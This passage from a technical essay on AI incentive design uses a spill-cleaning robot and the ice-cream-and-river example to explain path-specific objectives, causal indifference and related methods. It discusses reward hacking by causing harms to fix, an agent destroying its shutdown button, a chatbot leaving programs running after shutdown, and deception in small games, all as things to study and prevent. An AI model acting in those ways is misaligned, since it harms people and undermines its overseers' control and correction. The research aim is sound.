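| Choice at step 1 | Cost of the choice | Chance of a spill | Net result per spill | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0.1 | −10 + 10 − 2 = −2 | −0.2 |
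| Cause a spill | 1 | 1 | −10 + 10 − 2 = −2 | −3 |

Waiting is now better. If there is a spill, the robot still does better by cleaning it. By step 2 it has already lost the 10 for the spill, and cleaning brings it 10 − 2 = 8, while leaving the spill brings nothing.

The household only has to see whether there is a spill. It doesn't need a causal diagram or have to find out where the spill came from. The charge also works on harms that the robot fails to prevent. Suppose the robot could tighten the leaking pipe at step 1, which would reduce its reward by 0.1. Under the original bounty, it would give up an expected gain of 0.8 by doing so. Under the new scheme, it would avoid an expected loss of 0.2, so it tightens the pipe.

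One drawback is that the robot pays for accidents too. This doesn't change how a robot behaves, but a repair firm would not sign a contract on which it expects to lose 0.2 per round. Paying the firm a flat fee of 1 per round solves this. The firm then expects 0.8 if it waits, the same as under the original bounty, and −2 if it causes a spill. It gets the fee either way, so the fee does not affect its choice.

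The scheme looks like potential-based shaping, but it departs from the theorem at the end of the run. In the undiscounted case, the theorem assumes that every run finishes in the same end state, which has a single potential, say 0. A robot that leaves a spill on the floor then moves from a state worth −10 to one worth 0 when the run ends, and gets its 10 back without cleaning anything. It does better to leave the spill, because it avoids the penalty of 2 for cleaning. This follows from the theorem, because without any bounty the robot receives only penalties, so its best policy is to do nothing, and shaping preserves that policy.

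To get the floor cleaned, the household has to leave the charge in place when the run ends with a spill. The extra reward then changes the optimal policy, as it should, because it has become the objective. Apart from the robot's own costs, its total reward depends only on the state of the floor at the end. This is close to the measure that Russell and Norvig, in their footnote, preferred for the vacuuming agent.

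Scoring only the end state ignores what happens before it, so a spill that lasts an hour lowers the robot's score no more than one that lasts a minute. The robot has no reason to delay cleaning or to hurry, and a household that minds the wait has to penalize every minute the floor is wet. The scoring also deters spills only weakly. Causing a spill is worse than waiting by 2.8, with 1 for tipping the bucket and an expected 1.8 for extra cleaning. If knocking the bucket over also saved the robot a detour worth 5, it would knock it over, mop up, and come out 2.2 ahead.

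### When the remedy is worth more than the loss

The charge and the credit were equal because the household cared only about the floor, and valued a cleaned floor exactly as much as one that had stayed dry. Suppose instead that the household values a spill at −4, counted once, and its remedy at 10. If the robot's rewards follow those values, causing a spill is worth −1 − 4 + 10 − 2 = 3 and waiting is worth 0.1 × (−4 + 10 − 2) = 0.4, so the robot goes back to tipping over the bucket.

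With a charge of $c$ and a credit of $b$, causing a spill pays when

$$0.9\,(b - c - 2) > 1$$

or when the credit exceeds the charge by more than about 3.11. This is the threshold from the original bounty again, applied to the excess.

Potential-based rewards don't help here. To value a remedied spill above no spill at all, the household has to treat "cleaned up after a spill" as a different state from "never had a spill". It can give the first a potential of 6 and the second 0, with −4 for a spill still on the floor, and the rewards will again follow the formula. But the robot no longer goes round a loop, because it ends up in a state the household values more than the one it started in. It is therefore acting in line with the household's values, unlike the bicycle, whose circles defeated the purpose of its reward.

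Nobody is likely to value mopping this way, but people value some other responses to harm very highly. When a stranger pulls a child out of a river, the courage seems good in itself, as well as for preventing a drowning. A nurse's compassion also seems good in itself, as well as for relieving pain. Neither could exist without some danger or pain to respond to.

The philosopher G. E. Moore gave a general account of how this could be so in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He held that many valuable things are organic unities, wholes whose value bears no regular proportion to the sum of the values of their parts. A beautiful object that nobody sees may be worth very little, and so may awareness by itself, but awareness of a beautiful object may be worth a great deal. In the book's last chapter, *The Ideal*, Moore applies the principle to "mixed goods", wholes that are good although something evil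 or ugly is an essential part of them. His examples include courage and compassion. If he is right, the fact that a harm alone is worth −4 does not rule out a value of 6 for the harm and its remedy together.

Moore did not think this could justify producing the harm. Courage and compassion require an awareness of something evil, but the evil can be imaginary, as it is for somebody moved by a tragedy on stage. He judged that a real evil always outweighs the good of the response. He concluded that it is not good for suffering to exist so that people can feel compassion for it, and he rejected attempts by believers in a good God to justify the world's evils on such grounds. He allowed that an appeal to organic unity was valid in principle, but saw no reason to think it succeeded in any actual case.

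Moore's view implies that the household has misjudged the values, because a real harm and its remedy never have a combined value above zero. This is a judgement about how large the two values are, so someone who weighs them differently will still want the spill.

Another reply does not depend on the relative sizes of the harm and the good. Compassion includes wishing that the suffering did not exist. A man who pushes a swimmer under so that he can experience rescuing her lacks compassion, so the good that was supposed to make up for the harm never comes about. On this view, the value of a remedy is a reason to respond well to existing harms, not to create new ones.

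The reply works less well when one person causes the harm and another responds to it. If an arsonist sets a house alight to give the fire brigade a chance to be brave, the firefighters' courage is real. Anyone who condemns the arsonist for something other than the damage must hold that the courage, though valuable, does not count in favour of starting the fire. Someone who thinks that every good outcome is a reason to bring it about will not accept this. Most people would judge the arsonist this way, though, and a designer who agrees needs an objective that reflects that judgement.

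Making the charge and the credit equal solves part of the problem. If the household lowers the credit to 4, the robot stops causing spills, but it will also leave any spill that costs 5 to clean, even though the household values the remedy at 10. If the household raises the charge to 10 instead, the robot will turn down a job worth 6 that leaves a permanent stain, even though the stain does only 4 worth of damage. The household wants the remedy's extra value to count when the robot decides whether to clean, but not when it decides whether to spill. If rewards depend only on the state of the floor, that extra value affects both decisions.

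## The person on the short path: an objective that blocks one causal route

The household's difficulty comes from an objective that counts every consequence of an action, whichever causal route leads to it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose leaving some causal routes out of the score. Their example is an agent rewarded for reaching an ice-cream cone before it melts. If the agent takes the long path, it arrives late and earns only 1. The short path is worth 10, but a person is standing on it, next to a river. The agent can push the person into the river and then walk through.

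| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long route | earns 1, run ends | earns 1, run ends |
| Take the short route | nothing happens | earns 10, run ends |
| Push | person lands in the river, earns 0 | nothing happens |

An agent that maximizes total reward pushes the person and then takes the short route. This isn't quite a manufactured problem, because the agent gets no reward for pulling the person out again. But the causal structure matches the spill example: a directed path runs from the decision through the harm to the utility, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the person's position. It has this incentive even though the rewards concern only the ice cream, so leaving the person out of the reward function doesn't protect them.

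A designer could subtract 11 from the agent's reward for every push, so that pushing and walking through would be worth −1. Farquhar and colleagues accept that this would work here, and they judge how well their agents behave by the return with this penalty included. Their method is meant for cases where nobody can specify the right penalty.

### Delicate and stable parts of the world

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world delicate if it is both hard to write a reward for and easy to damage by deliberate influence. They give five reasons the reward might be hard to write. There may be no acceptable ranking of the possible states, as with people's political views. An acceptable ranking may exist, but the designers can't be trusted to describe it. The agent may be able to tamper with the mechanism that applies the reward, so the designers can't enforce any penalty. The law may forbid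 the reward, as when a trading program would profit from moving a market price. Or the designers may want a division of roles, as when judges apply the law without regard to political consequences.

When a reward is hard to write, the usual response is to try to write a better one. Farquhar and colleagues instead try to remove the agent's incentive to influence the delicate part. This is safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that an agent with no incentive to influence it is unlikely to harm it.

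A puzzle box that opens when someone presses the right spots is easy to open on purpose, but fumbling with it, or even using it as a mallet, won't open it. Similarly, if a website makes users type a sentence before it deletes their files, hardly anyone will do so by accident, but the requirement won't stop an intruder. Removing the incentive to manipulate something helps in such cases because only deliberate action does much damage.

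Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure from many directions. They also admit that a designer can show that a system is unstable by finding one harmless-looking behaviour that damages it, but has no comparable way to prove stability. The person beside the river is a doubtful case, because a clumsy agent could knock them in without any incentive to do so.

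### Following an effect along one route

A designer who wants to leave one route out of the score needs to know how much of an action's effect travels along it. The lecture example worked this out for a single intermediate variable, attendance. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) defines this quantity for any set of routes.

The standard illustration is a birth-control pill that affects the risk of thrombosis, a blood clot. According to Weinberger's summary in *Path-Specific Effects*, the pill raises the risk by producing a chemical in the blood and lowers it by preventing pregnancy. A trial comparing women who took the pill with women who did not would measure only the sum of the two effects. Weinberger describes a path-specific effect, roughly, as the change a cause would produce if it acted along only one path.

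Blocking the other paths means choosing values for the variables on them, and Pearl shows that this choice can change the effect. Suppose a drug works only in combination with aspirin, and a patient takes aspirin only when treated with the drug. The drug has no effect if we hold aspirin at the level the patient would take without treatment, which is none, but it works if we hold aspirin at a full dose. Pearl calls the effect "natural" when the blocked variable keeps the value it would have had without the treatment, and "controlled" when the experimenter picks the value. Path-specific effects extend the natural version.

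Blocking a path also differs from fixing a variable. Suppose the manufacturer wants to know how well the drug would work if it no longer caused headaches. Setting everyone's headaches to zero would also remove headaches that have other causes, so the manufacturer needs to remove only the drug's influence on headaches.

Pearl's general method can be followed in a small model with four variables. $X$ influences $Z$ and $W$, $Z$ influences $W$ and $Y$, and $W$ influences $Y$. With invented functions,

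$$Z = 2X, \qquad W = Z + X, \qquad Y = Z + 10W$$

The reference value is $X = 0$, which makes every variable 0. Changing $X$ to 1 gives $Z = 2$, $W = 3$ and $Y = 32$. To find how much of the change in $Y$ comes through $X \to Z \to W \to Y$, we pass the new values along those three arrows and the reference values along the other two.

1. $Z$ receives the new value of $X$, so $Z = 2$.
2. $W$ receives the new value of $Z$, which is 2, but the reference value of $X$, which is 0. So $W = 2$.
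3. $Y$ receives the new value of $W$, which is 2, but the reference value of $Z$, which is 0. So $Y = 20$.

The route accounts for 20 of the 32. No single value of $Z$ can isolate it, because $W$ has to receive 2 while $Y$ receives 0. Pearl's method therefore assigns values to individual arrows rather than to variables.

For the general definition, let $G'$ be the set of arrows along which the change may travel. Each variable's function $f_i$ becomes

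$$\bar f_i = f_i\big(\mathrm{pa}_i(G'),\ \overline{\mathrm{pa}}_i,\ \varepsilon\big)$$

where $\mathrm{pa}_i(G')$ are the parents whose arrows belong to $G'$, $\overline{\mathrm{pa}}_i$ are the values that the remaining parents would have under the reference value of $X$, and $\varepsilon$ stands for the background variables. The path-specific effect of $x$ on $Y$, relative to a reference value $\bar x$, is the total effect of $x$ on $Y$ in this altered model. Pearl writes it as $SE_{G'}(x, \bar x; Y, \varepsilon)$.

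### Scoring an action as if the person stayed put

Farquhar and colleagues turn this measurement into an objective. They divide the state of the world at each step into a delicate part $Z$, such as the person's position, and a robust part $S$, such as the agent's position and the ice cream. The agent's action influences the next value of both parts, the parts influence each other, and both can influence the reward.

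A path-specific objective (PSO) scores an action by its path-specific effect on total utility. To apply it, a designer needs three things: the set $G'$ of permitted arrows, a default action $\bar a$ to serve as the reference value, and a policy $\pi$ that stands in for the agent's later decisions, so that only the present decision is left to choose. The score of an action $a$ is

$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\varepsilon) = SE_{G'}(a, \bar a;\, \mathcal{U}, \varepsilon)$$

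From the present step onward, $G'$ omits the arrows to the next delicate state from an action and from the robust state. If the arrows from the robust state remained, the agent could affect the person indirectly, for example by wetting the path so that they slip.

Proposition 1 of the paper gives a simpler way to calculate the score. Up to a constant that is the same for every action, it equals

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}(\varepsilon)$$

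This is the utility that would result if the agent took action $a$ but the delicate state had the values it would have had under the default action. The constant is the utility of the default action, and it does not affect which action scores best.

The proof follows Pearl's construction. Once the arrows into the delicate state $Z$ are removed, the action cannot affect $Z$, so $Z$ keeps the values it would have under $\bar a$. Every function that takes $Z$ as an input receives those values, while the rest of the world responds to $a$ as usual.

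Now suppose the default action is to leave the person alone. The score is then calculated as if the person were still on the path, even after a push. Pushing the person and trying the short route scores 0 because the path counts as blocked. Taking the long route scores 1, so the agent chooses it and gives up the cold ice cream.

With these payoffs, however, pushing and then taking the long route also scores 1. A small discount for delay breaks the tie. At a factor of 0.9 per step, the agent gets 1 for leaving at once and 0.9 for pushing first. If pushing past the person instead saved time on the long route, the agent would push. The PSO removes the benefit that reaches the agent through the person's position, but it does not penalize moving them.

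There is no ICI under the definition that uses two copies of the decision. The PSO in effect fixes the copy that acts through $Z$ at the default action, so the agent's choice does not affect the values of $Z$ used in the score, and the two sides of the test are always equal. The altered diagram has no directed path from the action to the delicate state.

The causal link still exists in the real environment, so the agent can still affect the delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a trained agent's incentives should be read from the altered model, because that is the model for which its behaviour is optimal. They also warn that the agent may systematically affect the delicate state as a side effect of pursuing something else.

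The arrows out of the delicate state remain, so the agent still responds to where the person is. This matters if somebody falls in by accident.

### Estimating what would have happened

Computing the score requires knowing what values the delicate state would take under behavior that may never happen. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* gives a criterion which implies that experiments alone cannot provide estimates of the path-specific effects in this setting, except for effects within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues therefore calculate the effects in simulation and offer three ways to fill in the missing values.

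With a policy baseline, the designer chooses a trusted policy, such as standing still, and simulates how the delicate state would develop under it. "Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" describes this as the most principled choice, but it needs a good simulator of the whole system. A state baseline instead uses a rule for how the delicate state usually changes by itself. A fixed state assumes the delicate state stays as it is now. The designer then only has to record the current state, but the assumption is reasonable only if little change is likely.

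The choice of baseline can change what the agent does. Suppose the person is about to walk off the path. A policy baseline that simulates the agent standing still will predict a clear path, so the agent waits and earns 10 without touching anyone. With a fixed state baseline, the score is calculated as if the person will never move, so the agent takes the long route and earns 1. A state baseline gives the better result only if its rule accounts for people's tendency to move on.

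All three remove the ICI, as long as the estimate does not depend, even indirectly, on the agent's present action. If the designer updated the person's estimated position from a camera image taken after the push, the blocked route would open again. If the estimate always matched the actual result of the agent's actions, the PSO would become the ordinary objective.

A PSO removes the incentive even when the default action is a bad one. If the default action were to push, the score would treat the path as clear, and the agent would repeatedly try the short route while the person stood in the way. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which deals with AI systems that change people's preferences, holds that the right baseline depends on the context. Minimal intervention may suit some settings, while the baseline for a teaching program might be a human tutor. The paper proposes limits on how far a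 system may shift people's preferences from the baseline, both at each step and in total, whereas a PSO sets no limit and only leaves the shift out of the score.

### When the person falls in anyway

Farquhar and colleagues tested three agents on the barging problem. One pursued the ordinary objective. The other two pursued a PSO with a fixed state, and one of these had a 10 per cent chance of acting at random at each step.

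| Agent | What it does | Stated return | Score under the PSO | Corrected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | pushes, then takes the short route | 10 | – | −1 |
| PSO, no random actions | takes the long route | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PSO, 10% random actions | adapts to where the person is | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

The PSO agent earns a tenth of the standard agent's stated return. Its designers intended this, because the stated return leaves out the harm to the person. The agent achieves the highest possible corrected return, although it never observes that return.

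The agent that sometimes acts at random occasionally pushes the person in by mistake. Once the person is in the river, it deliberately takes the short route and collects 10. If each slip is equally likely to be either of the two actions the agent did not choose, a rough hand calculation shows that it pushes the person in on about 5.3 per cent of runs and earns 9.5 on average from there. Its expected stated return is then about 1.45, and subtracting 11 for every push leaves a corrected return of about 0.87. Both are close to the reported values. An agent that made the same slips but never used the short route would have a corrected return of about 0.42.

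By this measure, using the open path is better. Farquhar and colleagues regard the behaviour as desirable in many cases, because the agent adapts to changes in its surroundings without using the delicate state as a means to an end. Pearl's headache example has the same structure. After the drug's influence on headaches is removed, people can still get headaches for other reasons, just as the person can still fall in for other reasons after the agent's influence on the person's position is removed from the score.

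The adaptation depends on recording the fixed state again at every decision. If the designer recorded the person's position only once at the start of the run, the score would treat the path as permanently blocked, and the agent would take the long route even when nobody was in the way. With a new record at each decision, any harm that has already occurred becomes part of the current situation, even if the agent caused it one step earlier. This does not encourage further slips, because when the agent scores a push in advance, it still counts the person as staying on the path.

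Removing the incentive to cause a harm therefore does not stop an agent from using a harm that has already occurred. Whether this is welcome depends on the use. Walking past somebody who is struggling in the water seems callous, and the corrected return is a poor guide because it penalizes the push but does not reward a rescue. Neither the PSO nor the corrected return would give the agent a reason to help the person out of the water if doing so lowered its return by 0.5.

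The agent also has no reason to prevent the fall. Suppose the person stumbles and the agent could steady them. Doing so would lower the score by 0.1 with no gain to offset it, whatever the default action is, because the person's position in the score does not depend on what the agent does. The agent therefore lets them fall. By the counterfactual test, this is not a manufactured problem, since the agent would do the same if the short route were worthless, but the person gets just as wet.

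The same pattern looks more promising for a household that pays for repairs. The household wants a robot that earns a reward for cleaning up a spill that has already happened but gains nothing by causing one.

### An earlier proposal with a shutdown button

The idea of ignoring one causal route is older than path-specific objectives. In *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, Taylor and Olah (2016) wanted an AI system to pursue a goal without trying to influence a particular thing, such as the program that calculates its reward or the button that shuts it down.

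They call the agent's action $A$, the variable to ignore $B$, and the outcome $C$. The objective compares two probability distributions over actions, $d$ and $d'$:

$$v_d(d') = \mathbb{E}\big[U(C)\big], \quad A \sim d,\quad A' \sim d',\quad B \sim P(B \mid do(A)),\quad C \sim P(C \mid do(A'), do(B))$$

An action drawn from $d$ determines the button, and a separate action drawn from $d'$ determines everything else. The distribution $d$ is optimal if, with $d$ determining the button, no $d'$ scores higher than $d$. In a PSO the designer picks the default action, but here it comes from the agent's own behaviour.

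Their example has four actions and a goal that depends on whether anyone has pressed the button. If not, the agent's utility is the number of paperclips it makes. If so, the agent should shut down.

| Action | Does the button get pressed? | Utility if pressed | Utility if not pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | no | 10 | 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | yes | 5 | 0 |
| Make 10 paperclips | yes, by a human | 0 | 10 |
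| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | no | 0 | 9 |

An ordinary maximizer destroys the button and earns 9. Under the new objective, no single action is optimal. If the agent destroys the button or shuts down at once, the button stays unpressed, and with the button held unpressed, the agent would have done better to make 10 paperclips. If it makes 10 paperclips, a human presses the button, and with the button held pressed, it would have done better to shut down at once. If the agent presses the button itself, it would have done better to shut down without the effort of pressing.

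The only solution is to choose at random between shutting down and making 10 paperclips. If the button is pressed with probability $p$, shutting down scores $10p$ and making paperclips scores $10(1-p)$. These are equal at $p = 0.5$, so the agent picks each half the time. Both then score 5, while destroying the button scores 4.5 and pressing it scores 2.5. Taylor and Olah point out that a solution of this kind always exists, by Kakutani's fixed-point theorem.

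The agent leaves the button alone, as intended, but does badly at its own goal. If it shuts down, nobody has pressed the button and it has made no paperclips. If it makes paperclips, a human presses the button. The utility is 0 in both cases. The score of 5 comes entirely from combinations that never occur, such as making 10 paperclips while the button stays unpressed. A PSO can fail in the same way if the agent's real actions strongly affect the delicate state, because the agent then plans for a situation it will not face.

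*A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a reply to Taylor and Olah, suggested using a separate distribution, fixed in advance, to determine whether the button is pressed. This is closer to the PSO, but the comments on the reply raise two problems. One is that the fixed distribution may have little to do with how the agent actually behaves. If it consists of random actions, which give humans no reason to press the button, the agent will be confident that nobody will press it and will not check.

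The other problem is a loophole: the agent could enter a lottery and arrange for the button to be pressed whenever it loses. The ticket then wins in every case where the button stays unpressed, so an agent that considers only those cases will buy a ticket. Such an agent treats the unpressed button as an observation. A PSO instead sets the button by intervention, which does not change the lottery result, so the ticket is worth no more than usual.

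*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) treats Taylor's version as a special case of a PSO and calls it causal indifference. In the paper's shutdown problem, a chatbot chooses how to talk to a user, the user may then ask it to shut down, and the chatbot chooses whether to obey. Causal indifference scores the chatbot's policy in two imagined cases, one where an intervention produces the request and one where an intervention prevents it, and adds the scores. Both cases count however the chatbot talks, so it has no incentive to steer the user toward or away from the request.

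An older method, utility indifference, gives the chatbot a compensating reward if it receives a shutdown request. This also removes the incentive to influence the request, but the chatbot chooses its early conduct as if no request could come, so it may create other programs that keep running after it has shut down. Causal indifference gives it a reason to prepare both for receiving a request and for not receiving one. Neither method gives it a reason to keep the user properly informed, just as the PSO agent has no reason to steady somebody who stumbles.

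Farquhar and colleagues find the same structure in several other methods. Decoupled approval, a defence against reward tampering, asks for feedback on a different action from the one the agent took. They interpret this as a policy baseline that uses the agent's own policy with a fresh random draw. Counterfactual reward functions, which score an agent by the reward function that would have resulted if it had behaved differently, also use a policy baseline. A recommender that learns a model of its users' preferences and then freezes it uses a fixed state. Another method moves agents between environments during training, but this only weakens the incentive because the agents return to the same environments after a set number of steps. Farquhar and colleagues point out that all of these methods rely on stability, which earlier work had not acknowledged.

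More recent work removes other paths from the diagram. *MONA* removes those by which an action could earn reward through later steps, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the state its action immediately produces but not on any later state. Designers don't have to decide which parts of the world are delicate, a question that Farquhar and colleagues describe as a complicated ethical one.

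### What a blocked route leaves in and shuts out

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) objects that blocking the route does not prevent harmful influence. It considers people whose preferences change over time, and groups the PSO with objectives that score a system by the preferences people would have had without it. In one example, a man called Derek initially prefers to become a poet, so a system that scores by his initial preferences encourages him to become one. Becoming one changes his preferences, and he now dislikes being a poet, scoring it at −10 per step. The system keeps encouraging him because it does not count his new preferences.

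This does not contradict Proposition 1, because the two papers define an incentive differently. Under the 2024 paper's definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy changes how the person's preferences develop, compared with a system that does nothing. That definition includes side effects, unlike the definition of an ICI. Derek's preferences change because of what he does, and the system gains nothing from the change itself. Farquhar and colleagues would say that his preferences are not stable. They met the same difficulty in a simulated recommender system, where a PSO slowed the drift in users' tastes but did not stop it.

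The paper's other objection is that a system with such an objective would not aim to improve people's preferences beyond how they would have developed anyway. That improvement may be the whole purpose of a tutor's or therapist's work.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tested PSOs in two small games, where a similar loss appears. In one, a defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It earns 2 if the other player does not attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The other player sees only whether the defender retreats, and attacks if it does. A weak defender can therefore earn 2 by pretending to be strong, but only 1 by retreating honestly. During training, Sahbane and colleagues removed the route from the defender's choice to the attacker's. The defender could then influence only the reward for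 matching its action to its strength, and it learned to be honest.

In the other game, an informer knows a number and a second player bets on it. The informer usually earns reward when the bet is right, but in a tenth of rounds it can earn more by getting the second player to bet on a wrong number. The informer can earn reward only by influencing the bet. With that route removed, every policy scored the same, so the informer learned nothing, not even to report the number truthfully.

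Sahbane and colleagues compared this with shielding, which checks each new policy for deception and keeps a known safe policy if the check fails. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games. These are one-step games in which the other player's policy is fixed, and the check runs through every possible situation, which would be impractical in a large problem. But PSOs have a problem in the second game that does not depend on its size. Honest and deceptive reports affect the bet through the same causal route, so a PSO that blocks the route removes the reward for both. A robot paid to remove spills has a similar problem, since it can earn its bounty only by changing whether there is a spill.

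## The cleaning robot again: paying for repair without paying for the spill

The robot can earn its bounty only by changing the floor, so its score needs to treat its two decisions differently. A path-specific objective (PSO) can count the bounty when the robot decides whether to clean, but not when it decides whether to cause a spill. Farquhar and colleagues cut every arrow into the delicate part of the world in all their examples, but their definition works for any set of arrows, so the household can choose a different set to cut. The calculations below apply the definition to the spill example and do not appear in their paper.

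As before, an accidental spill happens in one round in ten, and cleaning a spill costs the robot 2 and earns it 10. The household now also counts a loss of 4 for every spill, once, at the moment it happens. Cleaning does not cancel this loss. The spill $S$ therefore has two separate consequences:

$$D \to S \to H \qquad\text{and}\qquad D \to S \to C \to B$$

$D$ is the robot's choice at step 1, $H$ is the loss, $C$ is whether the robot cleans, and $B$ is the bounty. If $k(D)$ is whatever the choice itself costs or saves the robot, the total utility is

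$$U = k(D) - 4S + 10C - 2C$$

Tipping over the bucket has $k = -1$ and waiting has $k = 0$. A robot that maximizes $U$ cleans every spill, so $C = S$. It gets 3 from tipping over the bucket and 0.4 from waiting.

### Cutting every route to the floor

The most obvious use of a PSO is to treat the state of the floor as delicate at both steps. This works at step 1. At step 2, the robot earns the bounty by turning a wet floor into a dry one, but the score is now calculated as if the floor were in the state the default action would produce. If the default is to leave the spill, the floor counts as wet whatever the robot does, so cleaning scores −2 and leaving the spill scores 0. If the default is to clean, the floor counts as dry whatever the robot does, so it receives 10 whether or not it mops, and mopping still subtracts 2. The robot doesn't clean under either default, for the same reason that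 the informer in the betting game of Sahbane and colleagues learned nothing.

The household could reward the robot for mopping instead of for a dry floor. The causal path from mopping to that reward doesn't go through the state of the floor, so the cut doesn't remove it. But a robot that pushed a dry mop through the puddle would get as much reward as one that soaked the puddle up.

### Cutting the route from the choice to the spill

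Suppose the household instead cuts only the arrow from the step-1 choice to the spill. At step 2 the ordinary score applies, and the robot cleans for a net 8. At step 1 the score uses $S_{\text{wait}}$, the spill that would have happened if the robot had waited, for both the loss and the bounty:

$$\text{score}(d) = k(d) + (8 - 4)\,\mathbb{E}[S_{\text{wait}}] = k(d) + 0.4$$

Tipping over the bucket scores −0.6 and waiting scores 0.4, so the robot waits and cleans up accidental spills, as the household wanted. However, it leaves the bucket upright only because the score includes a deduction for tipping it over.

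If the bucket stands on the shortest way to the next room, knocking it over might save the robot a detour worth 2 instead of costing 1. Knocking it over then scores 2.4 against 0.4 for waiting, so the robot does it in every round. The loss of 4 does not deter it, because that loss reaches the score only through the arrow that the household cut to remove the reward for spilling. A robot that lost 4 for every spill and had never been offered a bounty would go around the bucket, because knocking it over would score 2 − 4 = −2, which is worse than the −0.4 it expects from accidents.

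With the arrow cut, the robot still knocks over the bucket, but no longer for the sake of the bounty. Carey's test for this builds on a definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. Suppose an agent picks one policy over a worse one. It intends to influence a set of variables if the worse policy would have done at least as well with those variables set to the values they take under the chosen policy, and no smaller set would be enough. Under the ordinary objective, knocking over the bucket scores 6. Waiting would score 2.4 with the saved detour alone, 4 with the spill alone, and 6 only with both, so the robot intends both. With the arrow cut, knocking over the bucket scores 2.4, and the saved detour alone is enough to raise waiting to the same score. The robot therefore intends only the saved detour, and the spill is a side effect, but the household still has just as many spills.

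Carey recommends a PSO when the designer is worried about deliberate manipulation and can accept some drift in the variable. He recommends an impact measure, which penalizes moving a variable away from a baseline, when the agent should actively keep the variable in place. The penalty gives the agent an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the variable, which the designer wants in this case. The household wants the robot to take care over spills, and the loss of 4 is already a suitable penalty.

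### Cutting the route from the spill to the bounty

The household can keep that penalty by approving the route from the choice through the spill to the loss, and cutting the arrow from the spill to cleaning. In the score for the step-1 choice, the loss then depends on the spill that the choice would really produce, while cleaning and the bounty depend on the spill that would have happened if the robot had waited:

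$$\text{score}(d) = k(d) - 4\,\mathbb{E}[S_d] + 8\,\mathbb{E}[S_{\text{wait}}]$$

Knocking over the bucket to save the detour now scores 2 − 4 + 0.8 = −1.2, and waiting still scores 0.4, so the robot goes around. The household cuts nothing at step 2, so the robot still cleans up accidents for a net 8.

The robot still has an ICI on the spill, but the incentive is to avoid spilling. At step 1 it has no ICI on the cleaning or the bounty, because no path leads to them from its choice in the altered diagram. This holds whatever the robot does at step 2. Carey proves that no policy for the other decisions can bring the incentive back if the graphical test finds no path when the analyst treats all those decisions as chance nodes.

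This objective also handles two cases that caused problems when the robot's reward depended only on the state of the floor. The robot cleans up a spill that takes 5 to clean, because the bounty is still 10. It also accepts a job worth 6 that leaves a permanent stain, because the stain does only 4 in damage. This fits the common judgement about the arsonist and the brave firefighters.

The loss penalizes spills, but the robot will still knock over the bucket if that saves it more than 3.6, which is the loss of 4 multiplied by 0.9, the chance that there would otherwise have been no spill. The household can raise this threshold to 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 by instead cutting the arrow from cleaning to the bounty, which keeps the deduction for cleaning in the score. That is the better choice if the household cares about the time the robot spends mopping up after itself.

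In either case the household has to know how much damage a spill does. Farquhar and colleagues designed PSOs for harms that nobody can write a reward for, and this version loses that advantage. If the household sets the loss at 1 when the real damage is 4, the first threshold falls to 0.9 and the robot knocks over the bucket to avoid the detour. A designer who cannot quantify a harm can still remove the path from the choice to the harm, but then has to rely on stability.

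The last term of the score, 8 times the chance of a spill after waiting, is the same for every choice, so the household can leave it out. The robot's step-1 decision then depends only on $k$ and the loss. In practice, this means training the step-1 decision without passing back the reward from step 2, as *MONA* does. This works only if the loss arrives early enough. If the spill rotted the floorboards a year later, the training would leave out that damage along with the bounty, and an overseer would have to add a step-1 penalty for the expected damage.

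### When the robot could have prevented the spill

The robot can also profit from a spill by failing to prevent it. Suppose the pipe behind the wall is certain to burst unless the robot tightens it at step 1. With the ordinary objective, tightening the pipe is worth −1 and letting it burst is worth −4 + 10 − 2 = 4, so the robot lets it burst. This counts as a manufactured problem because without the bounty the robot would have tightened the pipe, losing 1 instead of 4.

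If the route to the bounty is cut and waiting is the default action, letting the pipe burst scores −4 + 8 = 4 and tightening it scores −1 + 8 = 7. Tightening prevents the spill, but its score still includes the net 8 for cleaning the spill that waiting would have led to.

| Routes cut from the score | Does the robot clean? | Knock over the bucket to save 2, or wait? | Let the pipe burst, or tighten it? |
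|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | 6 against 0.4: knocks it over | 4 against −1: lets it burst |
| Every route to the floor, at both steps | no | 1.6 against −0.4: knocks it over | −4 against −5: lets it burst |
| From the step-1 choice to the spill | yes | 2.4 against 0.4: knocks it over | 4 against 3: lets it burst |
| From the spill to the bounty | yes | −1.2 against 0.4: waits | 4 against 7: tightens it |

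Comparing the robot's effects with those of standing still usually misses failures to act, but here the comparison affects only the cleaning and the bounty. The loss depends on what actually happens to the floor, so the robot incurs it whether it knocks over a bucket or ignores a leaking pipe.

Cutting the route from the choice to the spill gives a worse result for the pipe. The robot lets it burst because tightening it subtracts 1 from its reward and adds nothing. The floor still gets wet, but this is no longer a manufactured problem, because the robot would do the same if there were no bounty.

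### What experiments can measure

The score with the bounty's route cut depends on whether a spill follows the robot's actual choice and whether one would have followed if it had waited. A single round can show only the first. But as long as the loss and the bounty are separate utilities that are added together, the household needs only the rate of spills after each choice. It can measure both rates by having the robot make each choice in randomly selected rounds.

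The difficulty begins when a single utility depends on both the spill and the cleaning. Suppose the household gives one rating at the end of each round: 6 for a spill that the robot cleaned up, −4 for a spill still on the floor, and 0 if there was no spill, whether or not the robot mopped. The robot can now wait or hurry past the bucket, and hurrying saves it 2. In trials, a spill follows in 50 per cent of rounds when the robot hurries and 10 per cent when it waits.

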